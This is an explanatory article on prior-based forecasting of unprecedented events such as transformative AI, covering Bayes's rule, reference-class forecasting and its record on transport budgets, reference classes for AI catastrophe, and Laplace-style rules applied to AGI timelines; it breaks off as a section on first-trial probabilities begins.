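# Prior-based forecasting of unprecedented events such as transformative AI

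## What a prior is and what makes an event unprecedented

In prior-based forecasting, a forecaster gives a future event a probability from general considerations, before looking at specific evidence about that event. Statisticians call this starting probability a prior. For common events, the forecaster can estimate it from past cases, as an insurer does with death rates. Events that have never happened have no such record, so forecasters have proposed several substitutes. Much of the recent interest in these substitutes comes from people trying to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Such AI has never existed, but governments and funders still have to decide how seriously to take the possibility that it will arrive in the next ten or thirty years.

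### Bayes's rule

A prior is always prior to something. It is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before taking a particular body of evidence into account. The posterior is the probability the same person gives it afterwards. Bayes's rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century British clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two:

posterior = prior × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence overall)

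The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with US death records, where anyone can check the answer by counting. Of roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year. Someone who knows only that J. Doe was one of the 275 million should therefore start with a prior of 0.87% that Doe died that year. Suppose they then learn that Doe was at least 75 years old. About 57% of the people who died that year were that old, compared with 6% of the whole population, so that age was 9.4 times as common among those who died as among Americans overall. Multiplying 0.87% by 9.4 gives a posterior of 8.2%. Counting directly gives the same figure, since 1.36 million of the 16.6 million Americans aged 75 or older died. If a doctor's report on Doe arrived next, 8.2% would be the prior for that update.

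Another form of the rule, which matters more for what follows, compares the hypothesis with its denial. Of those who died during the year, 57% were 75 or older, compared with only 5.6% of those who survived. The ratio of these figures, called the likelihood ratio, is about ten, so learning Doe's age multiplies the odds of death by about ten. If the evidence is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, the ratio is one, and no amount of such evidence changes the prior.

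### How priors wash out

Everyone would accept J. Doe's prior, but on most questions people start with different priors. The usual reassurance is that enough evidence brings their views together. The textbook *Bayes Rules!*, in its chapter *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, describes three friends who disagree about how many recent films pass the Bechdel test, which requires a film to have at least two women who talk to each other about something besides a man. One expects most films to fail, and the average pass rate in his prior is 31%. Another thinks the test is so easy that nearly all films must pass, with an average of 93%. The third has no idea and treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

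The textbook's data are real films from three different years, and in each year about 46% passed. Applying its formula to all three friends gives these estimates of the pass rate:

| Friend | Before any films | After 13 films | After 63 films | After 99 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects most to fail | 31% | 38% | 43% | 44% |
| No opinion | 50% | 47% | 46% | 47% |
| Expects nearly all to pass | 93% | 71% | 55% | 53% |

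The gap between the first friend and the optimist shrinks from 62 percentage points to 8. Statisticians call this the washing out of the prior. Each friend's estimate is a weighted average of their prior and the pass rate in the sample. The optimist's prior carries as much weight as 15 films already watched, 14 of which passed, so it accounts for slightly more than half of the optimist's estimate after 13 real films and 13% after 99. The friend with no opinion is in effect applying Laplace's rule of succession, which this report later uses as a way of counting uneventful years. The estimates converge slowly, and if the pass rate stayed at 46%, the friends would have to watch more than 900 films before the gap fell below one percentage point.

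Mathematicians have proved general versions of this result. In the version in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, two people who follow Bayes's rule are both certain that their opinions will merge as they gather shared evidence, provided that neither has ruled out something the other thinks possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two worries about such theorems. First, they show that the two people will be certain of merging, which doesn't guarantee that they will merge. Second, the merging happens in the long run, which may be too long to be useful.

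The friends in the film example disagree about one number, but they agree about what counts as a film, what counts as a pass, and how each new film bears on that number. This agreement lets them learn from the data. Without it, even a lot of evidence can leave people's estimates unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example. After seeing a hundred black ravens and no others, most people would grow more confident that the next raven will be black. The rules of probability alone do not require this, because some consistent priors never generalise from past cases to the next one.

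### The problem of the priors

Philosophers have not settled what makes one prior better than another before the evidence comes in, a question they call the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is consistent with the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians add a further requirement, usually to spread confidence evenly over the possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

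Applying that requirement can give inconsistent answers. Suppose a square's side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Spreading confidence evenly over lengths gives a one-third probability that the side is under 2. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and a side under 2 means an area under 4, so spreading confidence evenly over areas gives three fifteenths, or one fifth. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes, two of the leading objective Bayesians, proposed looking for a prior that stays the same when the units or scale of measurement change. For the square, their approach gives one half whether one uses length or area, because it treats all doublings alike, and going from 1 to 2 is one doubling and going from 2 to 4 is another. This is an improvement, but it depends on a judgement that doublings should be treated alike, which nothing about the square establishes.

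### Base rates, the outside view and calibration

Practical forecasters mostly avoid this puzzle by basing their priors on experience. *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for the US Department of Defense, set out the method. It distinguished information about a particular case from information about a class of similar cases, now usually called a reference class. For a publisher considering a new novel, the first kind includes the novel's plot, style and author, and the second includes how novels generally sell. An outcome's base rate is its frequency within the reference class.

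Base rates and priors are easily confused, and Kahneman and Tversky were careful to distinguish them. A base rate is a kind of data, while a prior is whatever someone believed before the latest data came in. A forecaster can use a base rate as a prior, and often should, but a prior can also come from a theory or a hunch, and a forecaster may learn the base rate only after studying the case.

Kahneman and Tversky's main finding was that people neglect base rates even when they have them. Someone planning a building thinks about deliveries, strikes and weather, finds each delay unlikely, and forgets that the chance of at least one may be large. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking instead how long such projects usually take. The business scholar Dan Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman named these two approaches around 1993. The inside view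 starts from the details and causes of the case at hand, while the outside view starts from the record of similar cases. Their paper from that time, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which treats each problem as unique. Lovallo now regrets the term "outside view" because people take it to mean an outsider's opinion, when he and Kahneman meant statistics.

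The usual standard for judging these methods is calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained some quantity, such as the population of a country. The truth should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. People appeared to do worse when they knew less. The true figure fell outside their ranges in 28% of answers about the distance from New Delhi to Peking, and in 15% of answers about the nearly equal distance from London to Tel Aviv, which they knew more about. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and erred almost exactly as often as their stated probabilities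 implied. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback. A forecaster of an unprecedented event gets neither for that event, and has to hope that calibration on other questions carries over.

### Degrees of precedent

Every event is new in some respects and resembles earlier ones in others, so it is more useful to ask how many of the usual forecasting methods can't be applied to an event than whether it is unprecedented.

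A pandemic caused by a new virus has no identical precedent, but it has many similar ones. Robert de Neufville, who forecasts professionally for the prediction site Metaculus, classes pandemics with wars and famines as events that are historically routine, however much they disrupt people's lives. Because such events have recurred throughout history, a forecaster can estimate how often they happen.

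The first explosion of a nuclear weapon, in 1945, had no similar cases from which to take a frequency. De Neufville recounts that the bomb's designers expected it to heat the air to temperatures never before reached on Earth, and that they worried about a runaway reaction in atmospheric nitrogen. They calculated from physics that the reaction would die out because most of its energy would radiate away, but conceded a "distinct possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. The outside view was therefore nearly empty, but the inside view was fairly good, as it is for someone who sees a car approaching and doesn't need accident statistics. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) makes the same point with a meteor strike. A civilisation that had never suffered one could still estimate the danger from gravity and from watching other objects. People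 who agree on the mechanism can still be wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with 2.5 times the force they expected.

AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work raises a different difficulty. People can define it reasonably clearly, but they have not agreed on what would count as a similar event. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* concentrates on systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. A report from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then helped to run, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than paying a human to do it. The two definitions overlap heavily, though the first is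 about consequences and the second about abilities. Karnofsky considers several candidates for a similar event, each with its own record and starting probability. One can treat AGI as a research goal that people have pursued without success since the field's founding in 1956, as a jump in the growth rate of the world economy, or as the latest in a line of over-excited promises about AI.

Lovallo would probably still look for a reference class, since in his experience there is always one if the forecaster abstracts a little. Kahneman and Tversky likewise suggested that a problem that looks unique may no longer look so once it is reworded. For example, a company developing an unfamiliar product will find few comparable costs, but it can use many past projects to estimate the percentage by which it will overrun its budget. This is sound advice for such a product, but a forecaster can abstract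 from AGI in several directions, and nothing in the past shows which is right.

People disagree about how much to conclude from that. De Neufville accepts that a comparison becomes less useful as the resemblance weakens, but holds that a weak comparison is still better than none. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, for human extinction caused by AI specifically, past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insight but no number that a policymaker should rely on. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference between randomness and ignorance with a die that has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Judging by the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the true chance could be anything from one in six to four in six. Lohn argues that most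 of the uncertainty about risks from AI comes from ignorance, like not knowing the hidden faces, rather than from randomness, like the roll. He cites a study in which one group of people put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and another put it at 25%.

### Rival priors with nothing to separate them

A disagreement that large would matter less if time were sure to shrink it, as it did for the three friends and their films. Karnofsky gives an example of how far apart reasonable priors can be. In defending the claim that this century may be the most important in history, largely because of AI, he asked what prior a sceptic might hold. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and the chance that any given one is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions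 of years, the chance is below one in ten million. But if there is a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, the chance that they do it in any given one of those hundred centuries is about one in 1,000. These priors differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, though each follows from a sensible-sounding way of dividing up time.

Observations are slow to settle disagreements between priors. Under Bayes's rule, a person who thinks one possibility is twice as likely as another must still think so after seeing evidence that was equally likely under both, and rival accounts of where AI is heading may well agree about everything that has happened so far. The question is therefore whether any method can supply a trustworthy prior when no past case separates the rival ones.

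Some forecasters compare an unprecedented event with a class of past cases, and some count the years in which it has not happened. Others infer how long a situation will last from how long it has lasted already, a rule that people have also applied to trends in AI. Still others ask experts and experienced forecasters for an estimate. Researchers have also studied the priors behind ordinary people's guesses about everyday quantities, and have begun to look for similar priors in language models.

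## Forecasting from a class of similar events

A forecaster can get a prior for a new event by counting how similar past events turned out. This method, called reference-class forecasting, is the strict, statistical form of the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who brought it from Kahneman and Tversky's psychology into government, set out three steps in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and decides where in that distribution the new case belongs.

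Kahneman illustrated the method with a project of his own. He belonged to a team writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools, and the members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. About 40% of those teams had given up, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. The expert also judged this team to be slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

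The expert knew about the other teams but still made a guess in line with everyone else's. Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting such guesses by moving them towards the class average and widening the range around them to match the spread of the class. For the curriculum team, this would have meant replacing the estimate of 18 to 30 months with one of seven to ten years, plus a 40% chance of never finishing.

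### The record on construction projects

Transport projects suit the method well, because governments have built thousands of roads and railways and kept records of many of them. Flyvbjerg compared budgets with final costs, adjusted for inflation, and calculated how much a planner should add to a new budget to have a given chance of staying within it.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Past projects behind the uplifts | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying in budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
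|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 46 | 40% | 57% |

The uplifts come from the distribution of past overruns. Of the 172 roads, 80% overran by no more than 32%, so a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget on a motorway estimated at £100 million should ask for £132 million.

Cost forecasts had not improved in the 70 years that Flyvbjerg's data covered. He blamed optimism and the temptation to understate costs to win funding. He argued that poor data and crude models could not be the main cause, because errors of that kind would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as the models improved. A forecaster using a reference class does not need to know whether optimism or deliberate understatement is to blame, since the calculation starts from the final costs of past projects.

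The British government adopted Flyvbjerg's uplifts in 2004, and consultants first applied them that October to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants instead added the rail uplift of 40% for a 50% chance of staying within budget, which gave £357 million, and 57% for an 80% chance, which gave £400 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the whole project's overrun at 52% in real terms, between the two uplifts. The project team had claimed more than 95% certainty of staying within its budget. Among 63 light-rail projects elsewhere, about 6% had overrun by 143% or more, so Edinburgh's result was bad but not unusual.

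One tram project is a weak test of the method. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examines 39 large British transport projects approved after the government made the method compulsory. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 large public projects. Planners set the budgets to have a 50% chance of being met, and 62% of the projects met them. If the true chance were 50%, a result at least that good would still occur about one time in ten with 39 projects. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, they aimed for a 70% chance, but 53% of 68 projects met their budgets.

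These figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. The earlier review covered public projects of many kinds, not only transport. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, and in Kahneman's story the teams that gave up were 40% of the class. But the American comparison is hard to explain away. The American planners relied on a detailed simulation of the project's own risks, and the comparison suggests that past outcomes give a better budget. The method improves the average, but individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. A government with dozens of projects can tolerate that spread because the errors partly cancel, which can't happen when forecasting a single event.

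Flyvbjerg expected the method to work best for projects that are new to the people building them but use well-known technology. He acknowledged that it may miss outcomes that have no precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. In a more recent review, *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues say that questions remain about the method's validity and limits even for large construction projects.

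### The reference class problem

Flyvbjerg's first step is to choose a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new case. Philosophers have worried about the conflict between these demands since the nineteenth century, when the English logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing belongs to indefinitely many classes. For example, J. Doe's chance of dying was 0.87% when estimated from all Americans but 8.2% when estimated from those aged 75 or over.

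The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probabilities as frequencies within classes, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Doe, this is the older group. But suppose Doe also swims every day, and the only figures for daily swimmers cover all ages. Neither class contains the other, so Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle which to use. Narrowing the class further, to swimmers over 75 with Doe's exact medical history, soon leaves only Doe in it.

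In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separated two questions. The first is what Doe's probability of dying really is, if it changes with the class. Hájek answered that every probability is the probability of one thing given another, so the probability of death given that someone is American does not contradict a different probability given that they are also over 75. The second question is which of these probabilities a person should rely on, for instance when selling Doe life insurance. Hájek conceded that this problem remains.

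How much the choice of reference class matters depends on the event. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* arranges events along a spectrum. At one end is a coin toss, where past tosses are a highly reliable guide to future ones. For car accidents, an insurer could compare a driver with others in the same city, of the same age or with the same car, and the estimates might differ by around 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

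In 2015, when Greece seemed close to abandoning the euro, no country had ever left the eurozone. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long studies of forecasting, suggested that a Greek exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. These are very different kinds of event, and there is no reason to expect them to share a base rate. Tetlock still thinks classes like these are useful, even for surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. A forecaster who tries several of them at least learns how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

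The essay considers human extinction caused by AI much harder to forecast this way than the Greek case. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. The essay argues that none of these comparisons bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans and whether people would lose control of it.

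### Classes for an AI catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected past cases that bear on what would happen after the arrival of AGI more capable than humans. He considered two outcomes, human extinction and AI takeover, and measured takeover mostly as the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. The table gives his lowest and highest figures from each class of cases for the first fifty years after AGI arrives.

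| Reference class | Extinction | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 to 67% | almost 0 to 50% |
| Other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.06% | not estimated |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Governments and companies | not estimated | 5% to 50% |
| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.1% | 34% to 69% |
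| Defective products | almost 0 to 59% | not estimated |

He combined these in different ways and arrived at priors between one in 10,000 and one in six for extinction by 2070, and between 5% and 60% for takeover.

The estimate in the first row depends heavily on how the class is defined. About half of megafauna species (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, so the figure is 50% if the class of newly capable species contains only humans. Freitas-Groff also tried the class of great apes. It has eight living species, and as far as he knows only humans have wiped out others, so dividing by eight gives about 6%. Using the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.1%. He gave this row more weight than any other, partly because people who worry about AI often argue from what humans have done to other animals.

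He had no extinctions to count for earlier inventions, because an extinction would have left nobody to record it. He used a standard formula that in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. With *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimate is 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*). Grouping inventions into about nine broad categories gives 5%, while counting some eighty inventions separately gives 0.6%. Both estimates come entirely from the half-extinction that the formula adds. He thought this row should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because it ignores the long record of human survival. He trusted the extinction figure for existing AI systems even less, because AI had killed so few people that no curve he fitted to the deaths passed a statistical test.

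He estimates that takeover is much more likely than extinction, partly because of how he measured takeover. He treated governments and companies, which already control a large part of the world's assets, as a kind of superhuman agent. His measure would also give the same score to an economy in which AI did most of the work under human direction as to one that AI had seized. He says that takeover in this sense could even increase human potential, so his range of 5% to 60% is not the probability of a disaster.

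The choice of classes accounts for much of the remaining gap between his estimates for takeover and extinction. The species row is the only one in which both outcomes have actually happened, to animals, and its averages are similar, at 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for takeover. The gap comes from governments, companies and forecasts of automation, which have high figures for takeover and either a tiny figure or none for extinction. His averages also need some caution, because the 30.5% he gives for AI's share of the economy is below the bottom of the range it is supposed to average.

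Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that favours it. Freitas-Groff accepts that choosing and weighting classes takes judgement, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which one a high or low estimate relies on. For example, someone who expects a catastrophe is probably relying on what humans did to other species. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise but a weaker one of its result, since his extinction priors differ by a factor of more than 1,600 and he recommends them only as a starting point.

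### Economic growth as a reference class

Freitas-Groff's classes differ in kind, but forecasters can also get different classes from a single series of data, such as the history of economic growth, by looking back over different lengths of time.

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two hundred years. At 3%, it doubles about every 23 years. According to Karnofsky, AI that automated scientific research might raise the rate to 100% a year or more. Economic studies call growth explosive if it exceeds 30% a year, a rate at which the economy would double in under three years. Nothing like this has happened in the past two centuries, so explosive growth looks very unlikely when judged against that period. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI before 2036.

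Over several thousand years, however, growth has mostly accelerated. The economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 report by David Roodman for Open Philanthropy, extrapolated this pattern to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier described the same history as a series of jumps to faster growth, first with farming and then with industry, and suggested that another jump might follow. On this view, the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a pause in the acceleration.

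The recent record has more and better data, but its two hundred years of steady growth all belong to one industrial era, so they are closer to one case than to two hundred independent ones for predicting whether that era will give way to a faster one. The longer record includes changes of era, but only a couple, and economists still dispute whether it shows one continuous acceleration or several separate periods.

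Roodman urged readers to treat his projection loosely. His model cannot fully account for a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution. It also assumes that population keeps growing as the world gets richer, but richer people have lately had fewer children, which could slow economic growth unless machines replace the missing workers. A companion Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible. Karnofsky uses the long record of growth to make a modest argument, that steady growth does not create a strong presumption against transformative AI this century.

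### Whether AI belongs with ordinary technologies

The same disagreement underlies a wider dispute about AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet. Electricity transformed industry, but over decades, because factories and institutions had to reorganise themselves around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, but they don't claim that its effects will be small.

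People who share this view often add that "this time is different" arguments have a poor record. If someone points out that equipment shortages or slow organisations held back an earlier technology, the reply will be that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round the obstacle. No observation can count against this reply, because nobody has built that system. Historians with full archives still disagree about how much the internet added to economic output, so predicting the effects of an unbuilt machine from the concept of intelligence should be harder still.

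The argument that predictions of unprecedented technology usually fail is a serious warning, but it also relies on a reference class, so it depends on which predictions are included. People who make the argument tend to give examples of failed predictions rather than count successes and failures. The class would also include the correct prediction by the atomic bomb's designers that it would be unlike any earlier explosive.

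Earlier technologies such as electricity and television may be a good guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI, but they are little help in forecasting whether AI will be able to do all human cognitive work, because they offered no mechanism for doing it. Forecasters who think adoption is the bottleneck will therefore find earlier technologies a natural reference class, while those who expect AI to do the work of adoption as well, by redesigning factories and running them, will not.

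Karnofsky treats the resistance to claims about transformative AI as a question about the burden of proof. Most people doubt a founder who says their start-up will be the next Google, and he thinks they are right to, because hardly any start-ups become anything like Google. The founder's claim therefore has a low prior, though good evidence can still overcome it. He looks for the comparison that makes transformative AI sound too wild, and then asks how much evidence it would take to overcome the low prior that comparison implies.

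Karnofsky's most favourable prior for this being the most important century was about one in 1,000, while his estimate is 15% to 30%. By Bayes's rule, moving from that prior to his estimate requires evidence roughly 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That is a heavy burden of proof. Karnofsky acknowledges that a burden remains, but he thinks several facts already show that this is not an ordinary century. One is that current growth could not continue for more than about another 80 centuries before reaching physical limits.

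He gives less weight to the complaint that people have always over-promised on AI. According to the history he relies on, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts talked about human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. On this reading, there was only one period of inflated expectations about human-level AI, and one period is not enough to give a base rate for failed predictions.

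Karnofsky also objects to very general grounds for doubt, such as rejecting any claim that one's own cause is hugely important. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and a rule like this would lead them to conclude that they don't. He is right about that, but nearly everyone else who followed the rule would reach the correct conclusion. His objection is therefore a much stronger argument against treating a low prior as final than against starting with one.

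### What counts as an outside view

People describe nearly all of these arguments as taking the outside view, though the later ones differ from counting road projects. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) complained that the term had come to cover too much. Besides reference classes, he had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

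Kokotajlo mainly worried that the good record of reference-class forecasting gives undeserved credibility to other methods. For example, someone might say that, on the outside view, people in AI circles expect progress too soon, and then add ten years to their own forecast. The ten years come from intuition, whereas Flyvbjerg's uplifts come from 252 finished projects. Kokotajlo also responded to a remark that forecasters must use the outside view for the arrival of AGI because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the method would work much better if AGI had arrived many times before.

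He wanted people to name which of these methods they were using, not to give any of them up. In his terms, Roodman's projection extends a trend, and much of Freitas-Groff's work is analogy. He describes analogy as a reference class held to a lower standard, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. The species comparison fits that description well, because only humans are known to have caused the extinctions.

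Readers of the essay disagreed about the remedy. One reviewer thought people should ask each other what they mean, but shouldn't abandon a helpful distinction because it is misused. Another kept using both terms, taking "outside view" to mean reasoning from patterns and "inside view" to mean reasoning from mechanisms. But this reviewer agreed with Kokotajlo that calling Hanson's account of farming, industry and AI an outside view had made the reasoning sound stronger than it was.

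## Counting the years in which the event did not happen

Forecasters who disagree about which past events resemble AGI can still agree that it has not arrived in any year so far. It seems hard to get a prior from this record, because dividing the number of successes by the number of years gives zero. The same calculation would have given zero for the first aeroplane the day before it flew. The usual solution comes from a puzzle about the sunrise, an event that has happened every day so far.

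### The sunrise problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the *n* days so far. The simple fraction doesn't help here either, since after only three sunrises it would give the next one a probability of 1.

Laplace supposed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a known *p*, the chance of *n* sunrises in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. Averaging this over all the possible values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + 1 sunrises in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability of one more sunrise after *n* of them:

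probability of another sunrise = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Under the rule of succession, the probability of another sunrise is the fraction of sunrises in the record after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure. Forecasters call these a virtual success and a virtual failure. After three sunrises, the rule gives four fifths.

As the philosopher John Norton recounts, Laplace dated the start of history to five thousand years ago, or about 1.8 million days, and used that count to set odds on the next sunrise. Laplace added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands why the sun rises. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the count.

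Even for such a person, the rule has an odd consequence, which is that anyone who follows it must be certain that an exception will come eventually, however long the record without one. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, give the formula. After *n* cases that all went one way, the chance that the next *z* all go the same way is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *z* + 1), which approaches zero as *z* grows. The Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan worked out that after 100 such cases the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all matching them.

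In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this by giving half of the prior to the possibility that there are no exceptions. The chance of an exception in the next case becomes 1/(*n* + 2)² instead of 1/(*n* + 2). For a technology that nobody has built after 64 years of trying, Laplace's rule gives 1/66 for the next year and Haldane's gives 1/4,356. The estimates differ only because Haldane's prior allows for the possibility that the technology is impossible.

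### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, applied Laplace's rule to AGI. He counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, to the end of 2020. With 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. To find the chance by the end of 2036, one multiplies the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years:

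65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, an estimate Davidson calculated in order to reject it. With no failures yet on record, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, though very ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. Because the rule starts with such high probabilities and lowers them only in response to failures, its estimate is still too high after 64 years without success.

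The answer also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops from 91% to 83%, and if each lasts a month it rises to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 67%, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors. Before any observations, the first method gave a quiet decade a 50% chance, and the second gave it about 9%.

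Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to make the trials shorter and shorter until their length no longer matters. After *T* years without the event, the chance of another *t* years without it is then:

1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*)

Gott's rule, which starts from the age of a thing, leads to the same formula. It gives a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 16/64), or 80%, that AGI will not arrive by 2036, so the chance that it will is again 20%. The formula does not depend on the length of a trial, but it is still too optimistic. One year after the Dartmouth conference, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the following year. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

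Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior that stays the same whether one measures rates per day or per year, much as Jeffreys and Jaynes did for the square. It works well when the event has happened before. For example, based on Chile's 14 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more since 1906, it gives a 56% chance of another before 2030, compared with 60% from Laplace's rule with yearly trials. Based on only the latest three earthquakes, it gives 62%, compared with 76% from the rule with monthly trials. But with no past events, it gives a 100% chance that the event will never happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add a virtual success, which is the only thing that keeps the forecast for an unprecedented event above zero.

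### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but made the forecaster choose the starting assumptions openly. One choice is the date from which to count failures, and another is what counts as a trial. The forecaster also sets the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success one would have given the very first trial, and the number of virtual successes, which controls how fast that chance falls as failures build up. After *n* failures, with first-trial probability *ftp* and *v* virtual successes, the formula is:

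probability of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/*ftp* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *ftp* is one half and *v* is 1. The formula Freitas-Groff used for inventions and extinction is the case where both are one half.

The two terms in the formula represent separate reasons for doubt, namely how hard the task looked at the outset and the record of failure since. When the task looked very hard, the failures lower the estimate only slightly. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller initially put the daily chance of rain at 1 in 2, the estimate falls to 1 in 12. If the initial estimate was 1 in 50, it falls only to 1 in 60.

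Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking which revisions to an estimate seem sensible. Suppose someone gives AGI a 1 in 100 chance in the first year, and a century of research then fails. With a tenth of a virtual success, the estimate falls to 1 in 1,100, which he thinks is an overreaction. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1 in 110, which he thinks is too little, because a century of failure had only about a 37% chance if the yearly chance was 1 in 100. He prefers values between one half and one, and mostly uses one. One is convenient because a first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of success within 299 trials.

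His central case uses that figure of 1/300, with yearly trials since 1956 and one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

AGI therefore has about a 4% chance of arriving by 2036, a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives. If research had begun only at the end of 2020, the same inputs would give 5%. The 64 years of failure lower this forecast by less than one percentage point.

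### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. The table shows its effect with the other inputs unchanged.

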